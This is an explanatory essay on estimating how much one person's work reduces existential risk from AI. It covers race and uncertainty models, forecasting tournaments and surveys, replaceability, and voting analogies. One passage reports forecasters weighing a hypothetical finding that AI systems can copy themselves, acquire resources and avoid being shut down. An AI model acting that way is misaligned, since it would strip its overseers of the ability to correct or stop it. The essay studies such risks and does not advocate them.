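A calculation can start from timing instead of the total risk that the field can remove. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* describes a race between researchers trying to learn how to prevent AI from killing everyone and people building an AI that would do so. Humanity survives if the researchers finish first, and one person can help by speeding up their work.

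The person's speed-up of the field is the organisation's share of all progress multiplied by how much the person speeds up the organisation. Suppose an organisation is responsible for 2% of progress and an employee makes it 5% faster. The field then moves 0.1% faster, so work that would have taken 20 years finishes about a week earlier. The employee makes the difference only if the dangerous AI would have arrived during that week. If it has a 3% chance a year of arriving around that time, the employee averts about 600 microdooms.

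This is far more than the 16 microdooms from the logarithmic model, mainly because the race model has no diminishing returns. It also assumes that the research eventually succeeds, so only the timing is in doubt. But its author adds that, without the employee, someone slightly worse would probably have done the job. If the replacement were 90% as effective, the employee would avert only 60 microdooms. The result also depends on how close the race is. If the chance of a dangerous AI arriving around that time were 0.3% a year instead of 3%, the 60 microdooms would fall to 6.

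The author calls the model's assumptions very strong and wrong. One is that progress towards dangerous AI does nothing to speed up safety research. Another is that safety is either completely solved or not solved at all.

### How uncertainty compounds

A product is usually more uncertain than any of its factors. Suppose an estimate has five factors, each with a 90% interval whose upper end is ten times its lower end, such as 1% to 10%. The product of the five upper ends is 100,000 times the product of the five lower ends. But if the factors are independent, they will almost never all be at their lower ends or all at their upper ends.

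If the uncertainty about each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, we can find the width of the product's 90% interval by squaring the widths of the factors' intervals in orders of magnitude, adding the squares and taking the square root. The five factors here each have a width of one order of magnitude, so the product's width is √5, or about 2.24 orders of magnitude, which is about 170-fold. An estimate with a midpoint of 10 microdooms would have an interval from about 0.8 to 130 microdooms and an average of 34.

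Because the widths are squared, the most uncertain factor largely determines how uncertain the product is. If one of the five factors spans a factor of 1,000 and the other four each span a factor of ten, the product spans a factor of about 4,000. Learning the exact value of one of the tenfold factors narrows this only to 2,900, while learning the value of the widest one narrows it to 100. For safety research, the widest factor is probably how much the research helps, so a better estimate of that would improve the result much more than a better headcount would.

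However, the factors are often not independent. Someone who thinks AI is very hard to control will probably give a high starting risk and also expect research to remove little of it. The product is less uncertain when a high value of one factor tends to come with a low value of another. A correlation of −0.5 between two of the five factors shrinks the interval from 170-fold to 100-fold, while a correlation of +0.5 widens it to about 280-fold.

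Ignoring such a connection can also bias the estimate. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views. On one, the risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it. On the other, the risk is 2% and research removes 25% of it. Research lowers the risk by half a percentage point on either view. But multiplying the average risk (26%) by the average share removed (13%) gives 3.4 points, nearly seven times the correct figure.

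Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued in 2011 that estimates built from rough guesses should be further corrected by combining them with a prior, which is what one would have expected before doing the calculation. Suppose a calculation gives 10 microdooms with a 170-fold interval, while general experience suggests about 1 microdoom with an interval from 0.1 to 10. Weighting each by its precision on the logarithmic scale gives about 2.8 microdooms. A sceptic could choose a lower prior and get a lower result, so the correction does not settle disagreements. Karnofsky also doubted that one could usually make this correction with an explicit formula.

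### A worked example: GovAI

The same method can estimate what an organisation contributes. NunoSempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022) applies it to the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, a research group that was at Oxford when it received one of the grants. The calculation follows one route by which GovAI might matter, its influence on the AI company DeepMind, using quick guesses:

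- a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens by then
- a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, if it happens in Britain
- a 50% chance that it goes well without GovAI, and 55% with GovAI

NunoSempere's stated inputs give 16.2 basis points, twice the reported result of 8.1 basis points, or 810 microdooms. The inputs put the chance that DeepMind builds AGI in Britain before 2030 at 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90, or 3.24%, and have GovAI making a difference of 5 percentage points in that scenario. Multiplying 3.24% by 0.05 gives 0.162%, or 16.2 basis points.

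The figure of 8.1 comes from also multiplying by the initial 50%. This treats an absolute change as a proportional one, counting the improvement as 5% of 50%, or 2.5 percentage points, when the stated improvement from 50% to 55% is 5 points.

NunoSempere then replaced the single guesses with ranges: 1% to 30% for the chance of AGI before 2030, 10% to 50% for the chance that it happens in Britain, 80% to 100% for the chance that DeepMind builds it, and 0.1 to 10 percentage points for GovAI's effect. The reported average was 0.52%, or 52 basis points, about six times the first estimate. NunoSempere found a difference of this size unsurprising.

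NunoSempere's software treats each range as a 90% interval of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives an average of 0.052%, or 5.2 basis points. The reported 52 therefore looks like a misplaced decimal point. Later in the same article the figure is 0.72%. With both corrections, switching to ranges lowers the estimate from 16.2 to 5.2 basis points instead of raising it from 8.1 to 52. The estimate falls mainly because NunoSempere became less optimistic about GovAI's effect, whose average fell from 5 percentage points to about 2.6.

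Neither correction matters much compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The ranges imply a midpoint of about 1 basis point and a 90% interval of roughly 0.06 to 20 basis points. NunoSempere based the 5-point improvement mostly on one promising sign, former GovAI leader Allan Dafoe's appointment as head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. The calculation also leaves out other ways GovAI might help and the possibility that DeepMind would have found someone equally good without GovAI.

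NunoSempere still considers this kind of estimate more legible than a direct judgement, because readers can examine and challenge each step. One participant in the same experiment guessed directly that a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reduces existential risk by 0.03%. If that means percentage points, it is 300 microdooms, but a reader cannot tell how much of it comes from the starting risk, the value of alignment research or Christiano's share of it. Factors that are written out can still be unreliable. In a later discussion of how to evaluate work on existential risk, NunoSempere warns that people who estimate each step may fail to convince others and may not trust the result themselves.

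## How reliable the underlying risk probabilities are

A citation error made the starting risk in Hazem's calculator wrong by a factor of 33, but people who have studied AI risk for years disagree with each other by even more. AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Millions of people discovered these estimates in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

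### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and reported the results in 2023. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. About half were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of forecasting short-term events, and the rest were experts on particular risks. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type, and later joined mixed groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

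By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. In Rodriguez and Harris' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, one of the organisers, says that the medians began at 0.5% and 6%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Any contribution calculated as a share of the starting risk will therefore also differ about eightfold depending on which group's median is used.

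Debate may not have caused even this much convergence. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, so the final medians come from a different mix of people, and Karger thinks news at the time may also have made the experts less worried. Some of the debates made no progress. For example, an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster would reply that they were just one philosopher's opinion.

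The experts also disagreed with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. Some participants answered zero to questions about extinction, and *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves those answers out of its averages.

Neither group was a random sample. About 500 people applied, and Karger calls the experts who took part a convenience sample. According to the tournament's report, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. This probably raised the experts' median, but nobody knows by how much.

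### A longer debate

The institute then tried a longer discussion with fewer people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues that Lohn cites, brought together 22 people with opposing views. Karger says participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and largely understood each other's arguments. The concerned group initially put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The published figures are 20% and 0.12%, so the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

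The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. They asked participants how much they would change their minds if each event did or did not happen. Learning whether the best of these events had happened would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance.

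The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of disasters, which included AI killing half of humanity, and the sceptics gave 30%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, and the sceptics could credit someone with removing more risk than the 0.1% they assign to this century if that person's work will still be useful centuries from now.

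### Surveys

Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives two examples of how much wording mattered in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent expected AI to match humans at every task by 2047 but not to be able to automate all human work until 2116. The median probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% when the question was about future AI advances causing it, but 10% when it was about humans' inability to control AI causing it. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, and the two medians cannot both be right. No individual necessarily contradicted themselves, because different respondents answered the two questions.

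*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey at a March 2026 Harvard University event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was 70%. They had chosen to attend and had just heard the case for the book's thesis, so they do not represent the public or experts. Their estimates were also conditional on AI development continuing unimpeded, whereas a stated p(doom) usually allows for efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

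### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed members of the public and found that the answers depended heavily on how they asked. They first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. The median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause, both between the superforecasters' and experts' medians.

A follow-up survey of the same sample showed respondents about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the risk of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. These were 600,000 and 750,000 times smaller than before, respectively, or almost six orders of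 magnitude.

The table shows the most risk that anyone could remove if each median were correct.

| Group | Event | Median probability | Largest possible reduction, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Tournament AI experts | AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| Sceptics in the longer debate | AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 1,200 |
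| Concerned group in the longer debate | AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 200,000 |
| Public, asked for a percentage | AI extinction by 2100 | 2% | 20,000 |
| Public, asked for "1 in X" | AI extinction by 2100 | 1 in 30 million | 0.03 |

If the last figure were correct, Jurkovic's estimate of 31 microdooms for the median professional would be about 900 times the total risk of extinction from AI.

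Both public answers are hard to regard as beliefs. If a probability is a fair betting price, someone who says 2% should value at £20,000 a bet that pays £1 million if AI causes human extinction. At 1 in 30 million, the same bet is worth about 3 pence. The respondents had learned nothing about AI between the two answers that could justify the change.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. But the examples clearly mattered, because when the organisers removed the least likely ones in another survey, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger is unsure whether these people are bad at judging small probabilities or are just trying to say that the risk is very low.

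The percentages may be too high for a similar reason. People rarely use percentages below 1, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 2% without considering 0.001%. Karger also mentions Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%. In both formats, respondents are probably turning a vague belief that extinction is unlikely into a number that fits the scale they are given.

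Examples can improve a guess, though. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely someone in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The correct answer is about one in 50,000.

By 2024 the institute had not tried the same comparison on superforecasters or experts. People who already had a number in mind would probably change it less. But even if the effect on experts were only a tenth as large, measured in orders of magnitude, it would lower their median from 3% to about 0.8%.

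### Why nobody can score these forecasts in time

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, so over the years they learn how often it rains when they say 30%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get feedback slowly and have few good short-term substitutes for the outcome. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts after human extinction, and survival until 2100 would hardly distinguish the tournament's two groups. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI and the experts gave 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

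One partial solution is to reward people for predicting what another group will forecast. Karger describes an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-term questions. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third received a reward based on the actual outcomes, and a third received a reward for matching a group of superforecasters. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. The tournament used this method alongside direct questions about long-term risks. But it can work for existential risk only if better reasoning brings people closer to the truth, not just to each other. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does, and add that participants in future tournaments could start from the medians already public.

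A person's effect on the risk is even harder to observe than the risk itself. Suppose we could run a trial with parallel worlds, half of them with the median professional from Jurkovic's model and half without. The number of worlds needed in each half, or arm, is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the professional. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a real one. With a starting risk of 20% and a reduction of 31 microdooms, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.000031², or about 2.6 billion worlds per arm. Half the contribution would require four times as many worlds. If the whole field had lowered the risk from 30% to 20%, about 290 worlds per arm would be enough to detect it.

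The contribution may still be nonzero, and we don't need to know the starting risk to within 31 microdooms to estimate it. Someone unsure whether the risk is 10% or 30% may still have good reasons to think that a piece of research closes off one route to catastrophe. But those reasons have to come from understanding how the research works, because we cannot observe its effect on the outcome.

### What short-term forecasts show

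Some of the tournament's questions were about the near future and now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about AI benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

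The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are only weak evidence that they are also right to worry more about extinction than the superforecasters do. The four AI results all reflect the same rapid progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Faster progress also doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. In the longer debate, even those sceptical of the danger thought very powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100.

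Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. Neither group beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so their mistakes about AI do not come from a general tendency to underestimate technology. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

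The lack of correlation may partly be due to the questions. Karger noticed that people who disagreed about existential risk often made similar short-term forecasts, and a question cannot show who is right if everyone gives the same answer. The next group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

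Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help with some long-term questions, but these forecasts were about kinds of events that had happened before.

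### The case against using the probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They consider three ways to justify a probability: past cases, theory and personal judgement. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and two reasonable choices of data might give risks that differ by 20%. No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to be used in this way. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit by observing thousands of small impacts and applying physics, but there is no such theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and when Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' explanations, they found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

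Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate rare risks, so a good record isn't enough reason to trust their estimates of those risks without an explanation. They imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. We would need about 100 million forecasts from each of them under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

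These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in their skill. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would be about events with a true probability below 1%, so a test of only such events could need just 1,000 or so forecasts. Karger hopes to learn from tests like this, which could ask people about deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Early results from a few hundred people suggest that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. But people who estimate rare accidents well may not estimate the risk from AI well, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that they do.

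They also suspect the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some people in AI safety may state a high p(doom) to show their commitment. Scoring rules may push estimates up too, because under one common rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a penalty that no later forecast can offset. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be the right estimate does best by reporting about 5%. However, that is also the right figure for calculating the expected benefit of reducing the risk, so it isn't an exaggeration for that purpose.

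Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using the probabilities in public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, which would presumably include someone choosing a career. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they support forecasting nearer events such as AI's effects on jobs.

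One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about the probability they consider unknowable. The reader also asked why policies should have to work well if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. In a note to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reason for governments to hesitate before imposing restrictions, but it does not make a low estimate of the risk more accurate than a high one.

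Karger replies that legislators who debate AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter, and that writing down a probability lets others challenge that assumption. He recommends repeating a calculation with both the superforecasters' and the experts' figures, and being less confident in the conclusion if it changes. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophes to estimate whether faster science does more good than harm, and many of his results depended on which group's forecasts he used.

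Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that it is unclear what "the risk from AI without safety work" would mean, a problem that better forecasting would not solve. Someone deciding whether to build a defence against asteroids can calculate the risk without one by ignoring any human attempt to deflect them. With AI, ignoring human activity leaves no risk at all, because people build the AI. It is also hard to separate growing AI capabilities from safety work, because companies already try to make their systems reliable and controllable for customers who want products that do what they ask.

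## What would have happened without the person

It may be unclear what the risk from AI would be if nobody worked on safety, but removing one person is a much smaller change. The rest of the field would carry on, and somebody else might do some or all of that person's work. Replaceability is the extent to which others would do it. A fully replaceable person has a D of zero, however useful their work is.

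### The runner-up and the people behind them

William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turned this one down, someone nearly as good would take it and perhaps save nine. By taking the job, she would then save one more life a week than her replacement would.

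MacAskill uses the argument to defend well-paid careers for people who donate much of their income. If Sophie didn't take a job at a bank, the person hired instead would probably give little away, so almost none of her donations would happen without her. He guesses that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. The donations could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as effective, which makes a factor of 20, and assuming that half the good done in the charity job would happen anyway doubles it. If nine-tenths of that good would happen anyway, as in Sophie's case, the same calculation gives 200.

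MacAskill notes that replacement can be considerably more complicated than this. Comparing Sophie only with the runner-up leaves out what the runner-up does after losing the job. Here is an example from AI safety, with invented numbers:

- A safety lab offers a research post to Ana, who would avert 10 microdooms in it. The runner-up, Ben, would avert 8.
- If Ana accepts, Ben goes to a policy institute and averts 6 there. The institute turns down Chloe, who would have averted 5, and she leaves the field.
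- If Ana works outside the field instead, Ben joins the lab and Chloe joins the institute.

With Ana in the lab, the total is 10 + 6 = 16 microdooms. Without her it is 8 + 5 = 13. We can also add up the gaps along the chain:

D = (10 − 8) + (6 − 5) = 3

Comparing Ana only with Ben would give 2 microdooms. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Benjamin Todd (2012) criticised this comparison and called the chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect". The chain can also end at a post that nobody else would have filled. If the institute would have hired no one in Ben's place, Ana's contribution is (10 − 8) + 6 = 8 microdooms, even though her own work has not changed.

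When people are equally productive in any post, the contributions of those in the middle of the chain cancel out. If Ben averts 8 microdooms at either organisation, D is (10 − 8) + (8 − 5) = 5, which is the difference between Ana's contribution and Chloe's. Ana should then compare herself with the person who narrowly fails to enter the field, who may be much weaker than the runner-up for her particular job.

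This assumes that the displaced people keep looking for safety work. That is reasonable for the jobs that *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* considers, where the next-best candidate has similar values and skills. If Ben had applied to the lab only for the salary and would otherwise have worked at a bank, the chain would stop with him and Ana's contribution would be 2.

80,000 Hours, which Todd and MacAskill helped to found, did much to popularise the replaceability argument and later qualified it. In its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, Todd argues that an employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, that the best candidate may be much better than the second best, and that the displaced candidate can do good elsewhere. He apologises for sometimes suggesting that a person's direct work typically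 makes almost no difference, and worries that this put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. Todd still thinks that the counterfactual contribution is smaller than the direct one, but nobody knows by how much in general. He suggests asking the employer what they would do if they could not hire you.

### How many jobs one applicant adds

The example with Ana fixes the number of posts, but an extra applicant can also change how many people a field employs. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses the standard model of supply and demand to estimate how many extra jobs come into being when one person joins a labour market. The newcomer lowers wages very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, and some other workers respond by leaving for another industry. The expected number of extra jobs is:

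extra jobs = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

Here e_d, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1%. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls after the same cut. If the two are equal, a newcomer adds half a job. If employers are three times as responsive as workers, the newcomer adds three-quarters of a job.

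The number of jobs a newcomer adds varies a lot between occupations. Where regulators or professional bodies fix the number of places, as with training places for British barristers, a newcomer adds almost none. In banking and consultancy, 80,000 Hours expects a newcomer to add less than half a job, because people there can easily move to other industries. In charities it expects between half a job and a whole one, because the staff care about the work and are less likely to leave when pay falls. An organisation that cannot find enough people who meet its standards gains nearly one employee when a suitable person joins.

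Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, thinks that last situation is common. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he says hires every good enough candidate it finds, so one person taking a job there doesn't keep anyone else out. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a firm has to set its hiring standard somewhere. As more good people enter finance, each further hire is worth less, so firms slowly raise their standards and turn away people they would once have accepted. Todd, also in the comments, estimated that each person who takes a job usually adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs.

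These estimates come from economic reasoning, and none is for AI safety. The 80,000 Hours analysis found few studies of elasticities in particular industries, and says that such studies need excellent data and often a natural experiment. Safety organisations that depend on grants may hire according to how much money they can raise, in which case a small fall in wages would have little effect on how many people they hire.

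### What the money does instead

A funder who loses a grantee can spend the money on someone else. Suppose an independent researcher receives $200,000 and averts one microdoom. If the researcher had not applied, the funder might have bought risk reduction elsewhere at $1 million per microdoom, the price Linch was comfortable paying. The $200,000 would then have averted 0.2 microdooms, so the researcher's net contribution is 0.8 microdooms. If the funder's other options cost $10 million per microdoom, the net contribution is 0.98.

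A researcher who averts only 0.1 microdooms with the same grant has a contribution of −0.1 at the lower price. The contribution is negative because the money would have done more elsewhere, even though the research itself is harmless. Leaving the funder's other options out of the estimate would make the research look like a small success.

### Results that would have come later

Charles Darwin had been working on natural selection for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing much the same theory in 1858. Without Darwin, biologists would still have had the theory, though probably without the mass of evidence he had collected for it. Much of what an individual scientist achieves may be work that someone else would have done later or less thoroughly.

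If someone else would eventually have done the same work, a person's contribution lasts only as long as the delay it prevents. Suppose a new safety technique prevents one kind of catastrophe, which would otherwise carry a risk of 10 microdooms a year for 30 years. If nobody else would ever have found the technique, its discoverer averts 300 microdooms. If someone else would have found it two years later, the discoverer averts 20. And if no AI system could cause that kind of catastrophe during those two years, the discoverer averts nothing, because the technique would have been ready in time anyway.

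The race model from the earlier discussion of absolute estimates depends on the same idea, with the gain spread over the whole field. Finding one result two years early speeds up the whole field by two years only if everyone else was waiting for it. If other researchers could have worked on different problems in the meantime, the field gains less.

AI systems that do safety research could turn more contributions into speed-ups. If an automated researcher will be able to produce a result two years from now, a person who produces it today brings it forward by at most two years. That could still be very valuable if dangerous systems arrive within those two years, or if people need the result to check the automated researcher's work. Automated research would make the value of a person's contribution depend much more on when they do the work, and less on how good the next human applicant is.

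### Contributions that matter only at a threshold

80,000 Hours argues in its analysis of labour markets that one extra applicant can matter in expectation, even though employers may not react to that applicant at all. If one extra worker has no visible effect but 1,000 do, each has on average a thousandth of their combined effect, because any one of them might be the person who causes an employer to hire.

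When an outcome depends on enough people taking part, averaging over the threshold works only for someone who doesn't know how close it is. Suppose a funder will open a new research centre, worth 100 microdooms, once 50 qualified people have applied. An applicant who has no idea how many others there are, and thinks every position in the queue equally likely, has a 1 in 50 chance of being the fiftieth, so their application is worth 2 microdooms. It would be worth the full 100 if they knew that 49 people had already applied, and nothing if they knew that only ten would ever apply.

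Elections are the best-studied case of one person's action deciding an outcome. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* says that someone "saves humanity" in the same sense that a voter makes their candidate win when the other votes are evenly split.

### The chance that one vote decides an election

No single vote has ever decided an American presidential election, so nobody can count how often it happens. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, show how to estimate the chance anyway. The candidate who wins a state normally receives all its electoral votes, and the candidate with a majority of these becomes president. A vote is therefore decisive only if two things are true:

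P(decisive) = P(the state is tied without the vote) × P(the state decides the election, given that it is tied)

One person's vote can change a state's result only if the state would otherwise be tied or one vote short of a tie. Say a state has a million voters, and forecasters expect the Democrat to get 51% of the vote with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the Democrat's share has a 1.76% chance of landing between 49.95% and 50.05%. That range contains about 1,000 possible vote counts, all roughly equally likely, so each, including a tie, has a chance of about 1 in 57,000. If a tied state has a 1% chance of deciding the whole election, the person's vote has about a 1 in 5.7 million chance of being decisive.

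The chance of a tie in the state depends heavily on the forecast. With an expected share of 60% and the same standard error, it drops from 1 in 57,000 to about 1 in 13 billion. Gelman, King and Boscardin put the chance of casting the decisive vote at about 1 in 10 million for close elections like the one in 1992, varying roughly tenfold between states. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) repeated the exercise with polls from the week before the 2008 election. It estimated the chance at about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. Jurkovic's estimate of 31 microdooms for the median safety professional is about 300 times the chance that a voter in one of those four states would cast the decisive vote.

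Some people get far smaller probabilities by treating voters as independent coin tosses. If each of a million voters has exactly a 51% chance of choosing the Democrat, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. This wrongly assumes that anyone knows the 51% exactly. Gelman, King and Boscardin criticise such models because they don't reflect how uncertain people are before an election. People can make the same mistake about existential risk. Someone who is certain that humanity will fall far short of making AI safe will conclude that one more researcher cannot matter, but even a little doubt can raise their estimate of the researcher's effect by many orders of magnitude.

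Toby Ord has found a lower limit that does not need a detailed forecast. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Andrew Gelman presents Ord's result, which requires only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. In an election with n voters and no electoral college, the chance of being decisive is at least about:

2 × P(the underdog wins) / n

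The underdog wins in about half of the n possible counts, so the average probability of each of those counts is 2 × P(the underdog wins) / n. A tie is at the edge of this half, nearest to the most likely count, which is on the favourite's side, so its probability is at least the average. With a million voters and a 20% chance for the underdog, the probability of a tie is at least 1 in 2.5 million.

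A reader objected that no theorem can guarantee such a limit. An intelligence officer who discovers the day before the vote that foreign agents control the voting machines should put the chance of casting a decisive vote at zero. Gelman agreed that the probability depends on the model and the context. The calculation is about someone who has ordinary public information and expects officials to count the votes.

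Recounts and court cases leave one vote's chance of changing the outcome about the same, even though officials never let a single vote settle an election. They spread the threshold over a range of close results. Suppose that courts decide any result within 1,000 votes of a tie, and that a candidate's chance of winning in court rises steadily from 0% to 100% across that 2,000-vote range. One extra vote then raises the candidate's chance by only 1 in 2,000, but the election is about 2,000 times as likely to land in this range as on an exact tie, so the two factors cancel out.

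### What elections have that AI risk lacks

Election forecasters can use near misses to estimate the probability of a tie. Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman, in *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, call close results "precursors" of a tie. An analyst can use past elections to estimate how often a result falls within 10,000 votes and divide by 10,000. This works because votes add up by a known rule, every vote counts the same, and the same theory applies to a margin of 10,000 and a margin of zero.

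The method fails even for some questions about elections. A month before the 2020 election, Morris and colleagues forecast that Donald Trump would get 33% of the vote in California. They could reasonably estimate his chance of reaching 35%, but they considered any model of how he might get from there to 50% completely speculative. They called the probabilities of such events "essentially unquantifiable with any precision".

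Estimating a person's effect on AI risk is much more like estimating the chance that Trump wins California than the chance of a tie in New Mexico, because nobody has a record of near-catastrophes from AI or a unit for measuring how close humanity came. Accidents with today's AI systems might one day serve as precursors, but only if someone can show how their frequency is related to the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers also do not each add an equal amount of safety, as voters each add one vote.

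Ord's limit does not carry over either, because in an election the range of possible shortfalls stops at n, and in safety work it may have no upper limit. Suppose survival requires a certain amount of safety work, nobody knows how much, and each researcher adds one unit. Humanity will probably do enough, but if it doesn't, the problem might need ten times the planned work or a million times. Spreading a 20% chance of failure over such a range can make the probability that one more unit is decisive arbitrarily small.

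Voting is also simpler in one way that matters for replaceability. When someone stays at home, nobody else gets to cast the missing vote.

### Unknown and undefined counterfactuals

If Ana took the job, nobody will see what the lab would have done without her, but there may still be evidence about it. The lab may have a shortlist with Ben's name on it, or a record of leaving posts empty whenever its first choice declined. A counterfactual like this may have a definite value even if nobody knows it.

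A different problem arises if nobody has specified what Ana does instead. The table shows how much her contribution varies in the example where her presence leads to a total of 16 microdooms.

| Without her work at the lab | Total averted, in microdooms | Ana's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves the field, and the lab hires Ben | 13 | 3 |
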